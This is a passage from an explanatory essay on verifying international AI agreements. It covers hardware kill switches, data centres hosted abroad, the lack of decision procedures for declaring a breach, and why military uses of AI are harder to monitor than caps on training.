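Plan A tries to limit what a cheater could gain and shorten the time others need to react. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new computing hardware. Countries could also put new data centres on foreign soil, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. If the deal collapsed, neither side could keep the computing power built up under it.

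Such measures would make cheating less attractive, but they would also create new dangers. A government might use the switches in an unrelated crisis or because of a false alarm, and hackers might get control of them. American officials who object to foreign influence over AI would also object to a Chinese off switch for American data centres. Destroying declared hardware would leave a hidden project untouched, so the response would also have to let the injured country use its own hardware again.

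Somebody must also decide that a breach has occurred. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see one another's computing power but includes no real procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the accused country will usually deny the charge, as Russia did for years over its missile, and a dispute about evidence could use up all the time available to respond.

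### Military uses of AI

Counting chips works for a cap on training because a large training run needs a lot of hardware. It works much less well for rules on how armed forces use AI, because the same chips can run a program that plans deliveries or one that selects targets, and an autonomous drone needs no data centre once its software is installed.

Inspectors at a monitored data centre would first try to tell whether its chips were training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues say that controls on how people use existing models would require more invasive measures. Checking a weapon would raise the NSCAI's objection about access to software, and inspectors would have to repeat the check after every update.

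A cap on training would also have to cover military data centres, where inspectors would need to tell permitted intelligence work from the training of a forbidden model without learning what the intelligence work was. Measurements of power use and network traffic might be enough in some cases, but a government would take a greater risk by letting foreigners install the measuring equipment at a secret site than at a commercial one.

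The time available to respond also differs between breaches. A country that secretly trains a more capable model needs months to overtake its rival, but one that has promised to keep a person in control of its drones could break the promise during a battle by changing a setting. In Gan's formula, the monitoring needed to deter cheating rises without limit as the time to respond approaches zero.

The other side could often change the settings on its own drones just as quickly, so a country might gain little by moving first. Limits on the number of drones or launchers would be easier to check, and would restrict the damage either side could do by switching settings. Gan's formula requires no monitoring when a country gains nothing by breaking a promise, which may be true of the nuclear pledges that the NSCAI supported.
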